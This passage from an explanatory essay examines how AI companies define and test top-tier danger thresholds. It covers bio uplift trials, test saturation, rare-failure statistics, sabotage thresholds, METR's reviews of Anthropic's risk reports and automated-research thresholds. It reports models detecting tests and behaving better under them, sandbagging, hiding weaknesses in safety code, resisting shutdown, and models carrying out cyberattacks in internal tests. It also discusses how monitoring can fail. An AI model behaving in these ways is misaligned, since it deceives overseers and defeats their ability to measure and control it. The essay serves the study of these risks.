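The bottom row represents four people with AI and five without it. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

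Other results were more favorable to AI. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could be anything from a hindrance to a substantial help.

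A bigger trial would narrow the range but wouldn't settle which tier the models belong in. OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" help to novices, and OpenAI hasn't said whether 1.4 times is meaningful, so someone would still have to decide that after seeing the result.

The other problem is delay. The trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published the results in February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, since GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. By publication, Anthropic was already assessing the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A shorter trial would have produced more current results, but it would probably have been even less conclusive because beginners would have had less time to finish.

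The evidence may have become more worrying since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strong biological safeguards by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" ("uplift" is the extra help that a model gives). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the remark, which Amodei made in a public reply to a critic. It is weaker evidence than a published trial, but it suggests that Anthropic no longer finds all of its evidence ambiguous.

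All of this concerns novices and known threats, which belong to the lower weapons tiers. A similar trial for the top tiers would be far harder to run. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could develop one from start to finish without a world-leading specialist. To test that directly, researchers would need teams of trained scientists working for months or years, and some comparison teams would need one of these specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The trial would also be dangerous, because a team that succeeded would have made a new pathogen.

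In practice, researchers have to test the parts of the job separately, on harmless substitutes. OpenAI, for example, tested how well Astra predicts the effects of changes to proteins. Researchers then have to judge whether a model that helps with each part could get a team through all of them. Hong and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they tested laboratory tasks one at a time and didn't ask anyone to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

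### How little a pass can prove

Tests lose their value as models improve, because eventually safe and dangerous models both pass. Researchers call this saturation.

Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 95 percent of the time and a harmless one passes it 90 percent of the time. Before the test, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous, and 190 of those would pass. The other 800 would be harmless, and 720 of those would pass. So 190 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or about 21 percent, which means a pass barely changes the company's original estimate of 20 percent.

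The company would learn more from a failure, which would lower the chance of danger to about 11 percent, but few models fail. Each additional test of the same kind adds little. Even if the model passed ten of them and the results were independent, the chance of danger would rise only to about 30 percent. Real tests overlap a great deal, so ten passes would usually raise it by less.

A harder test could be much more useful. If dangerous models passed 80 percent of the time and harmless ones only 10 percent, a single pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 67 percent. But a company can't easily know that it has such a test. Doctors can check a new blood test on patients known to have the disease, but nobody has a collection of models known to be able to help experts invent pathogens. The test designers have to estimate how such a model would score, and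 if they are wrong, a test that looks good could be useless.

Saturation affects general tests of ability too. METR measures the length of tasks a model can handle by how long they would take a person. In 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The Decoder reported that the plausible range ran from 8.5 to 55 hours and that METR was reaching the limits of its method. If a top threshold required a model to work alone for 40 hours, a company couldn't tell from this result whether the model had reached it.

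Companies can develop harder tests, but these take longer to write, run and grade, while new models keep arriving. The hardest tests also tend to resemble the dangerous activity most closely, so companies have to be more careful about who designs them and who sees the results.

### Ruling out rare failures

For some dangers, a company wants to know how often a model will do something harmful. Even if the model has never done it in testing, the company can't assume the rate is zero.

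If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the company would very probably have seen at least one failure.

After 100 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

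Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A popular model might perform a million tasks a day, so it would fail 100 times daily. That might be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but one failure could be too many for a model that can sabotage its developer or attack critical systems. Apollo ran one simulated task with Astra 10,000 times, which is a lot by the standards of outside testing. Even if Astra had never failed, those runs would have shown only that its failure rate on that task was probably below 3 in 10,000.

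The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand small variations on one scenario may reveal a lot about that scenario but little about anything else. If a model can detect tests and behaves better during them, extra trials don't help, because they only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests rather than in real use.

This could already be a problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and took this as a sign that there could be more.

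### Thresholds about a model's own conduct

Most capability thresholds are about what a person could do with a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for models that might cause harm on their own.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately good at pursuing goals on its own and hiding what it is doing. Together, these must make it plausible that the model, if somehow directed toward sabotage, could permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this applies first to models inside AI companies, where they might have a chance to tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

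This threshold is easier to assess than it looks, because a company only has to find out whether the model could do the damage if it had a hidden goal, not whether it has one. The company can look up how much access the model has and how much staff rely on it. It could even bring the model back under the threshold by removing some of that access, without changing the model.

Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient is the difficult part. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its models "will not carry out sabotage" of this kind. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rely mainly on what the models can't do. Later, the developer would probably have to show some combination of restricted access, reliable monitoring, and evidence that its models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it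 will meet this recommendation, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of where the model is running. A model reaches the threshold if it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a Tracked Capability Level, which ranks below the company's Critical Capability Levels.

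The words "cannot rule out" make the threshold depend on the company's evidence as well as on the model. If two companies had identical models, the one with worse tests should reach the threshold first, which gives companies a good reason to improve their tests. But Google DeepMind can accept the risk without further safeguards against the model's actions if it decides that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. To decide that, it still has to measure those tendencies or judge them without a good measurement.

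There is no agreed way to show through evaluations that a model has reached a top tier. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A better score therefore may not mean that a model is safer.

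### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company can argue for safety without a decisive test, by combining separate claims about misalignment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have overlooked a severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in all situations. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, it argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Each claim makes up for some of the weaknesses in the others, but several depend on judgments about how likely the company is to have missed something.

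Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate because its models had recently carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic had not set up those tests to measure how often models attack outsiders, so it learned something from the incidents that it had not learned from its planned evaluations.

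METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

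An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as the model improves, and it fails at about the point where the model enters a top tier. If the company's methods can't detect the higher risk, the company might not notice that the argument has failed.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of the risk report, so they couldn't check Anthropic's evidence directly. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to the company's comments. Companies have since promised to give assessors embedded in their offices access that should make later reviews more thorough.

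Experience with a model can fill some of the gaps that tests leave. In its earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said its confidence depended partly on several weeks of use without a serious incident. This evidence comes from real work rather than artificial tests, but a company can get it only by accepting the risk of using the model. That is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing mistake, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model will commit irreversible sabotage, especially since a patient saboteur might do nothing unusual for the first few weeks.

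METR also relied on later evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It would probably have disagreed with the argument if it had only had the evidence in the report (METR, 2026). Outside reviewers can notice when a report's evidence is too weak, but they can't fix the problem if the company has no better evidence to show them.

If monitoring lets a company catch a model's harmful actions in time, the company has less need to predict how often they will occur. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

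### Dangers without tiers

OpenAI sets High and Critical tiers only for dangers it can measure, using evaluations of abilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. The rule is sensible, but it means that the dangers OpenAI finds hardest to measure have neither tier.

OpenAI puts some of these dangers in what it calls Research Categories, which it plans to study further. They include:

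- acting alone over long periods, well enough to carry out something like a cyberattack;
- "sandbagging", or performing differently on safety tests from how the model performs in real conditions;
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for example by hiding weaknesses in safety code.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in this group. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the lack of a tier may reflect secrecy more than low danger.

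Several of these abilities used to have tiers. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a model autonomy category, with thresholds up to Critical. In 2025 the company made self-improvement its own category and moved acting alone and self-replication to the research list. It said its understanding of how these two abilities could lead to harm wasn't yet mature enough for the closer tracking that categories with tiers receive.

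Someone who reads only OpenAI's tiers could therefore overestimate how well the company can measure danger. OpenAI kept only the categories it judged measurable, and even these include a Critical tier for biology that no one can test directly. For misalignment, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead set thresholds for a danger they can't measure well. These thresholds are looser, but they at least require the companies to look at the danger.

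OpenAI describes a possible response to each danger on its research list, but it doesn't divide these responses into lower and upper tiers, so it hasn't said how much more dangerous an ability must become before the company would stop development.

Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are especially awkward to leave out because they affect every other category. For sandbagging, OpenAI suggests either finding a way to draw out the model's real abilities or using a cautious upper estimate based on results where the model wasn't holding back. The upper estimate is a good idea if OpenAI knows which results those are, but if the model held back consistently, OpenAI would have no reliable results to base the estimate on.

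### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A company can treat a model as belonging in a tier unless the evidence rules that out, so it doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous before it acts. OpenAI did something like this with Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

Requiring safeguards until a company can rule danger out is the best available answer to the measurement problem, and it also improves the company's incentives. A weak test leaves the company with expensive safeguards it may not need, so it has a reason to pay for a better test. If it needed safeguards only after proof of danger, a weak test would let it avoid them.

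Many of the alarms will be false, however. In the earlier example, 910 of the 1,000 models pass the saturated test. A company that treated every pass as a warning would apply the safeguards to 720 harmless models to protect against 190 dangerous ones, which is almost four false alarms for each real one. It would also miss the 10 dangerous models that failed. A false alarm at the lower tiers might mean some unnecessary filters that inconvenience a few biologists, but at the top it could mean stopping development. Staff who had seen several unnecessary halts might start to look for reasons to rule the danger out.

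Precaution is also hard to justify to anyone who doesn't agree with it. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it wanted the rest of the industry to act too. A company can spend its own money on precautions because it isn't sure its model is safe, but a government may want stronger grounds before requiring every company to do the same, and a competitor can say that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous.

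Precaution works better against misuse than against misalignment, because safeguards against misuse are easier to test. A company that isn't sure whether its model could help a weapons maker can still use harmless questions to test whether its filters block dangerous requests. A company that isn't sure whether its model would commit sabotage can restrict the model's access and monitor what it does. But it has to test that monitoring against simulated sabotage, and a model that can recognize a simulation may not try as hard as it would in real use.

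## Why is the threshold for automated AI research so hard to define?

AI companies do AI research every day, unlike weapons development, so they can watch whether their models speed it up. Google DeepMind may use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether a model has reached its thresholds, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it rewrote the definition twice in less than five months. Companies can measure how fast their models are improving, which should make this one of the easier top-tier thresholds to apply, but they also have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI and how fast is too fast.

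### A danger that speeds up the others

A model that is good at AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it helps build a better model, which does better research and helps build a better one still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop "very quickly". OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks could appear faster than it can identify and reduce them with its current oversight practices, and that people might lose control of the AI system.

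Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to test a new model and build safeguards for it. If a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, the safeguards are ready eight weeks before the next model. If one arrives every four weeks, the company will have three newer models by the time it finishes the safeguards for the first.

OpenAI treats a model reaching its High tier for self-improvement partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need for a Critical model. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds at the point where a model's research ability could reduce society's overall capacity to manage AI risks.

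### What counts as automated research

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as much impact as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" in 2024 | Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1: the model's use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Automation level 1: the model can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
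| Anthropic | None | The model could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |

Some of these thresholds describe a model that can replace people, and others describe how fast AI improves. A company could reach one kind without the other. If models replaced every researcher but worked no faster, or if they spent most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, progress might continue at its old pace. The pace could also double while people still chose which experiments to run. OpenAI and Anthropic guard against missing either case by counting both kinds of evidence.

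The replacement thresholds treat cost differently. A model that cost three times as much as the staff it replaced would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could qualify by automating the work of a small group whose tasks are unusually routine. If it means every team, the threshold is close to Anthropic's, which covers the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers.

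OpenAI doesn't say whether a "superhuman" agent has to be better than a typical researcher or the best one in the world, or which parts of the job it has to be better at. A model might write better code than anyone at the company and still choose worse research questions than a good graduate student.

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold contains no number, so "substantially" could mean 30 percent faster or five times as fast. It also applies only to a model that someone "has used" to speed up AI development. A newly trained model that could triple the pace wouldn't reach this threshold until staff had used it and progress had sped up. OpenAI's one-fifth test also can't be met until progress has sped up.

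### From 9-fold to 81-fold to 59,000-fold

Anthropic explains its doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year AI companies use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold gain, which Anthropic calls the "effective scaleup".

If the normal yearly gain is 9-fold, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The second year's gain multiplies the first, so the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, if progress runs r times as fast, the yearly gain is 9ʳ.

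OpenAI's Critical tier refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate. Anthropic's baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so a full year at five times that rate would give a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

| Speed of progress | Gain in one year | Time for a 9-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 12 months |
| Doubled (Anthropic) | 81-fold | 6 months |
| Five times normal (OpenAI) | About 59,000-fold | 2.4 months |

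OpenAI measures progress in generations of models instead of using this baseline, and its example is the step from o1 to o3. It says a step like that might take just four weeks at the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the pace only doubled, the same step would take ten weeks. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold while progressing far more slowly than OpenAI's one-fifth test requires, even though people might call both thresholds "automated AI research".

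The gap is wider still if AI can improve methods but can't speed up the supply of chips. Suppose computing power and methods each normally improve 3-fold a year, and computing power stays at that rate. For an 81-fold gain in one year, better methods would have to provide the other 27-fold, or 3³, which means improving three times as fast as usual. For a 59,000-fold gain, they would have to provide about 19,700-fold, or 3⁹, which means improving nine times as fast as usual.

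Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish. OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps researchers, so a model could reach it without coming close to doubling the speed of AI progress.

### Anthropic's three definitions

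Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The upper one concerned a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new threshold had the advantage of a fixed baseline, but some readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant that AI would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive.

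In April, Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it meant the progress of AI itself. It also added the 9-fold example and the option of replacing all its researchers. Anthropic described these changes mostly as clarifications, but it replaced the fixed historical baseline. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research.

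To apply the definition, Anthropic had to compare its actual progress with what it would have achieved without AI. It can only estimate the latter, because it can't run a second copy of the company in which nobody uses Claude. The estimate gets harder as AI is used in more of the work, because recent examples of research without it become rarer.

The problem is easiest to see when other sources of progress slow down. Suppose AI has been improving 9-fold a year. Then chips become scarce and researchers run out of easy ideas, so that without AI's help a 9-fold gain would take two years instead of one, or 3-fold each year. AI tools double the pace, which brings the yearly gain back to 9-fold. Anyone who looked only at the yearly gain would think nothing had changed.

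Under version 3.1, this could count as crossing the threshold, because progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. In July, version 3.4 ruled this out. Progress now has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

The table applies only the doubling test and assumes that the fastest earlier rate was 9-fold a year.

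| Other sources of progress | Yearly gain without AI's help | Actual yearly gain | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3-fold | 9-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Stay the same | 9-fold | 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed |
| Speed up | 27-fold | 81-fold | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps canceling out the help from AI, there may be a strong case that progress will continue at its current pace and not take off. This reasoning makes sense if the main worry is having too little time to prepare, because that time depends on how fast AI actually improves.

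But if the chip shortage ended and AI tools still doubled the pace of everything else, the yearly gain would jump from 9-fold to 81-fold. Anthropic would cross the threshold without any change in its models, and it would have had no warning from the threshold during the shortage.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. AI is improving twice as fast as it ever did before, but neither version counts this as a crossing, because most of the progress would have happened without AI's help. Anthropic would need a yearly gain of 729-fold to cross. The faster a company progresses by spending more on chips and staff, the more its AI has to contribute before the threshold applies. That is reasonable for a threshold about self-improvement, but regulators would have just as little time to react as if AI had caused the speedup.

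Version 3.4 also requires a more confident forecast. In April it was enough that a continuation of the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but since July that has to seem likely. The standard for the cause is lower, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling. Anthropic can therefore conclude that the threshold has been crossed without proving that AI caused the doubling, as long as it is fairly confident in its forecast.

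### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic was struggling with the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, before any of these rewrites. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because a crossing would have required it to explain the main risks from a misaligned model and how it had reduced them.

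That was a sensible response to a threshold Anthropic could no longer apply with confidence. Two weeks later, the company removed it. Anthropic created a separate threshold for sabotage risk, but no longer had a lower threshold for automated research. Its current policy says it "may be sensible" to add one that is earlier or easier to measure.

In September Anthropic tried a more direct measurement. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, along with figures on oversight and computing. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August.

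IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February. By August it was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

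Claude is grading its own contribution here, so any tendency to overrate it could raise the figure. The sample may also miss work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea. Still, these flaws would have to be very large, or have grown much larger since February, to explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

Converting that figure into a speed of progress is much harder. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of research time and now takes none. If the remaining 74 percent took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double its speed, the company would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. That is conceivable, because Claude helps with most of it. But Anthropic's threshold requires the speed of AI progress to double, which is not the same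 as doubling the speed of research work.

METR found it only plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic still told investors in November that it had met the threshold. It could do so because its policy requires it only to "observe or expect" a doubling.

A threshold that can be met by a forecast gives earlier warning than OpenAI's one-fifth test, but outsiders can't check the forecast until the period it covers has passed. Anthropic used its discretion to declare that the threshold had been crossed, which makes it harder to argue that it tightened the definition in July to avoid crossing it.

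Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop work when a model crosses the threshold, but it does require an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information. Anthropic must also delay development if it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

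### OpenAI's first High model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below High for self-improvement. In early September, the company also rated GPT-6 Astra below High.

Days after Astra's release, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI estimated AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a mid-career engineer's, each researcher would in effect have had three assistants, and High requires only one. OpenAI may think an agent's day is worth much less, or that much of the extra work adds little to the research. Either could be right, but the threshold doesn't specify how to convert hours of agents' work into "impact".

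OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduced the successor to Astra on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released outside the company to reach High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, remains below High. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra reached High, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

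The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra has sections on tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has a section on tests for High but none for Critical. OpenAI may have thought the model was too far from Critical to need them. But OpenAI's best public model had fallen short of High only four months before Astra reached it, so the company may need a Critical test soon.

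OpenAI is also trying to build something very close to what its Critical tier describes. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher as part of one of the company's three main goals, along with ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. If that researcher were superhuman, the halt clause would apply. If people stayed in the loop, OpenAI could argue that the research wasn't "fully automated", the phrase its framework uses to describe the Critical tier.

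Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced that any model has reached either of its research thresholds.

OpenAI's one-fifth and Anthropic's doubling are among the most exact figures in any top tier, but neither company has published a measurement that settles whether it has reached its figure. OpenAI's only positive finding is for a threshold without a number, and Anthropic's depends on a forecast. The figures let readers see how far apart the two thresholds are, but to apply them, a company would also need an agreed measure of AI progress and a credible estimate of what its researchers would have achieved without AI.

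## Would clear top-tier requirements cost companies too much?

A company that specifies exactly what its top tier requires may later have to spend money and lose time to competitors to meet those requirements. Companies often say they can't meet the strongest requirements alone, but critics suspect they don't want to. It's hard to tell inability from unwillingness, because a safeguard may be technically possible but too slow or expensive for any company that wants to keep up with its rivals.

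### What SL4 and SL5 would involve

A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights describes the attacker at security level 4 (SL4) as about 100 skilled people, backed by a state's resources, who spend a year and up to $10 million on one operation. At SL5, the attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

To reach SL5, a company would have to keep its weights on networks cut off from the outside world and use hardware that lets people run a model but not copy it. RAND says SL5 isn't currently possible and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic cited this judgment when it gave up its numbered levels. Isolating the weights also conflicts with serving customers, since a company with millions of them keeps copies of its weights in many data centers that connect to the internet.

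In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes in detail what Anthropic would have to give up for such security. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the company's policy that February, but he was giving his own views. He says people generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would need protection against state-backed hackers once its models reached the upper thresholds for weapons and AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or put so much effort into security that the effect was similar. For example, it might have had to offer its models only in very limited settings.

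A company therefore cannot reach SL5, at least on its own. Whether it can protect itself against more ordinary state operations depends more on what it is willing to give up. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could get that protection in time only by slowing down, which he thinks would be a mistake while other companies kept going.

### Two companies and one thief

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both treat level 4 security as the whole field's responsibility, because they believe the strongest protections do much less good if only one company has them.

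Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally good models, and a foreign state wants to steal one. A company that adopts strong security loses 4 points in money and delay. If the state steals either model, the companies each lose 10 points, including the harm to the world as their leaders see it. If only one company adopts strong security, it falls behind and loses another 3 points, while its rival gains 3. The table shows the result for Alder.

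| | Birch has strong security | Birch has weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Alder has strong security | −4 | −17 |
| Alder has weak security | −7 | −10 |

If Alder protects its model and Birch doesn't, the state steals Birch's model anyway. Alder loses 10 points from the theft, 4 from the security and 3 from falling behind, so it would have done better with weak security. But if Birch has strong security, Alder does best by matching it. Each company would protect its model if it could be sure the other would too.

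This changes if pulling ahead is worth more. If the lead were worth 8 points, Alder would lose only 2 points by keeping weak security while Birch had strong security, instead of the 4 it would lose if both had strong security. Each company would then do better with weak security whatever the other did, so both would choose it and lose 10 points, although they would prefer to lose 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it unless someone can check and enforce them.

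Anthropic has described the race in similar terms. As Quartz (2026) reported in June, the company said training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". It argued that a pause by one lab would only change who leads. A credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

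Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. In the example, suppose Birch's leaders expect to lose only 2 points from a theft. They would rather have both companies unprotected, at a loss of 2, than both protected, at a loss of 4. Alder's promise to cooperate would not persuade them to adopt the protection, so it would take a law or some other outside pressure.

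The argument works better for theft than for other dangers. A thief needs only one model, so the company with the weakest security determines how well everyone is protected. But a company that stops its own model from committing sabotage removes a danger whatever its competitors do. If each of two models had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, making one safe would cut the overall chance from nearly 10 percent to 5 percent.

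Anthropic replies that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence the others. This argument depends on how much the company's research and example reduce the danger from everyone else's models, which Anthropic has an interest in rating highly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers some evidence of influence on other companies. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

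An international agreement could reduce the security a company needs, possibly to below SL4. Anthropic recommends planning for the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, and a state that joined such a regime would no longer count as a threat to other members' model weights.

### Clauses about competitors

All three frameworks let a company's requirements depend on what its competitors do.

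| Company | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Its security matches what others apply to similar models | May judge that security adequate, even below the recommended level |
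| Anthropic | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay |

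OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely here on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds, given the models others have already released. The idea is reasonable, because a filter on one model protects few people if anyone can download another that explains how to make the same weapon. But every company can make this argument about the others. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own share small even though the total is about 5 percent a year.

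To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its own safeguards, and keep them more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but a company that only has to do better than the least careful developer could still weaken its safeguards a lot. The clause has little effect on Critical models so far, because OpenAI hasn't specified any safeguards for them that it could lower.

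Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all the relevant competitors are careful. This leaves a large gap, because neither condition is met when a rival is close behind and at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. That seems to be roughly the situation now. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

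Both duties also depend on the threshold for automated AI research, because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it has crossed that threshold. A model that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists wouldn't trigger either duty if it hadn't crossed the AI research threshold.

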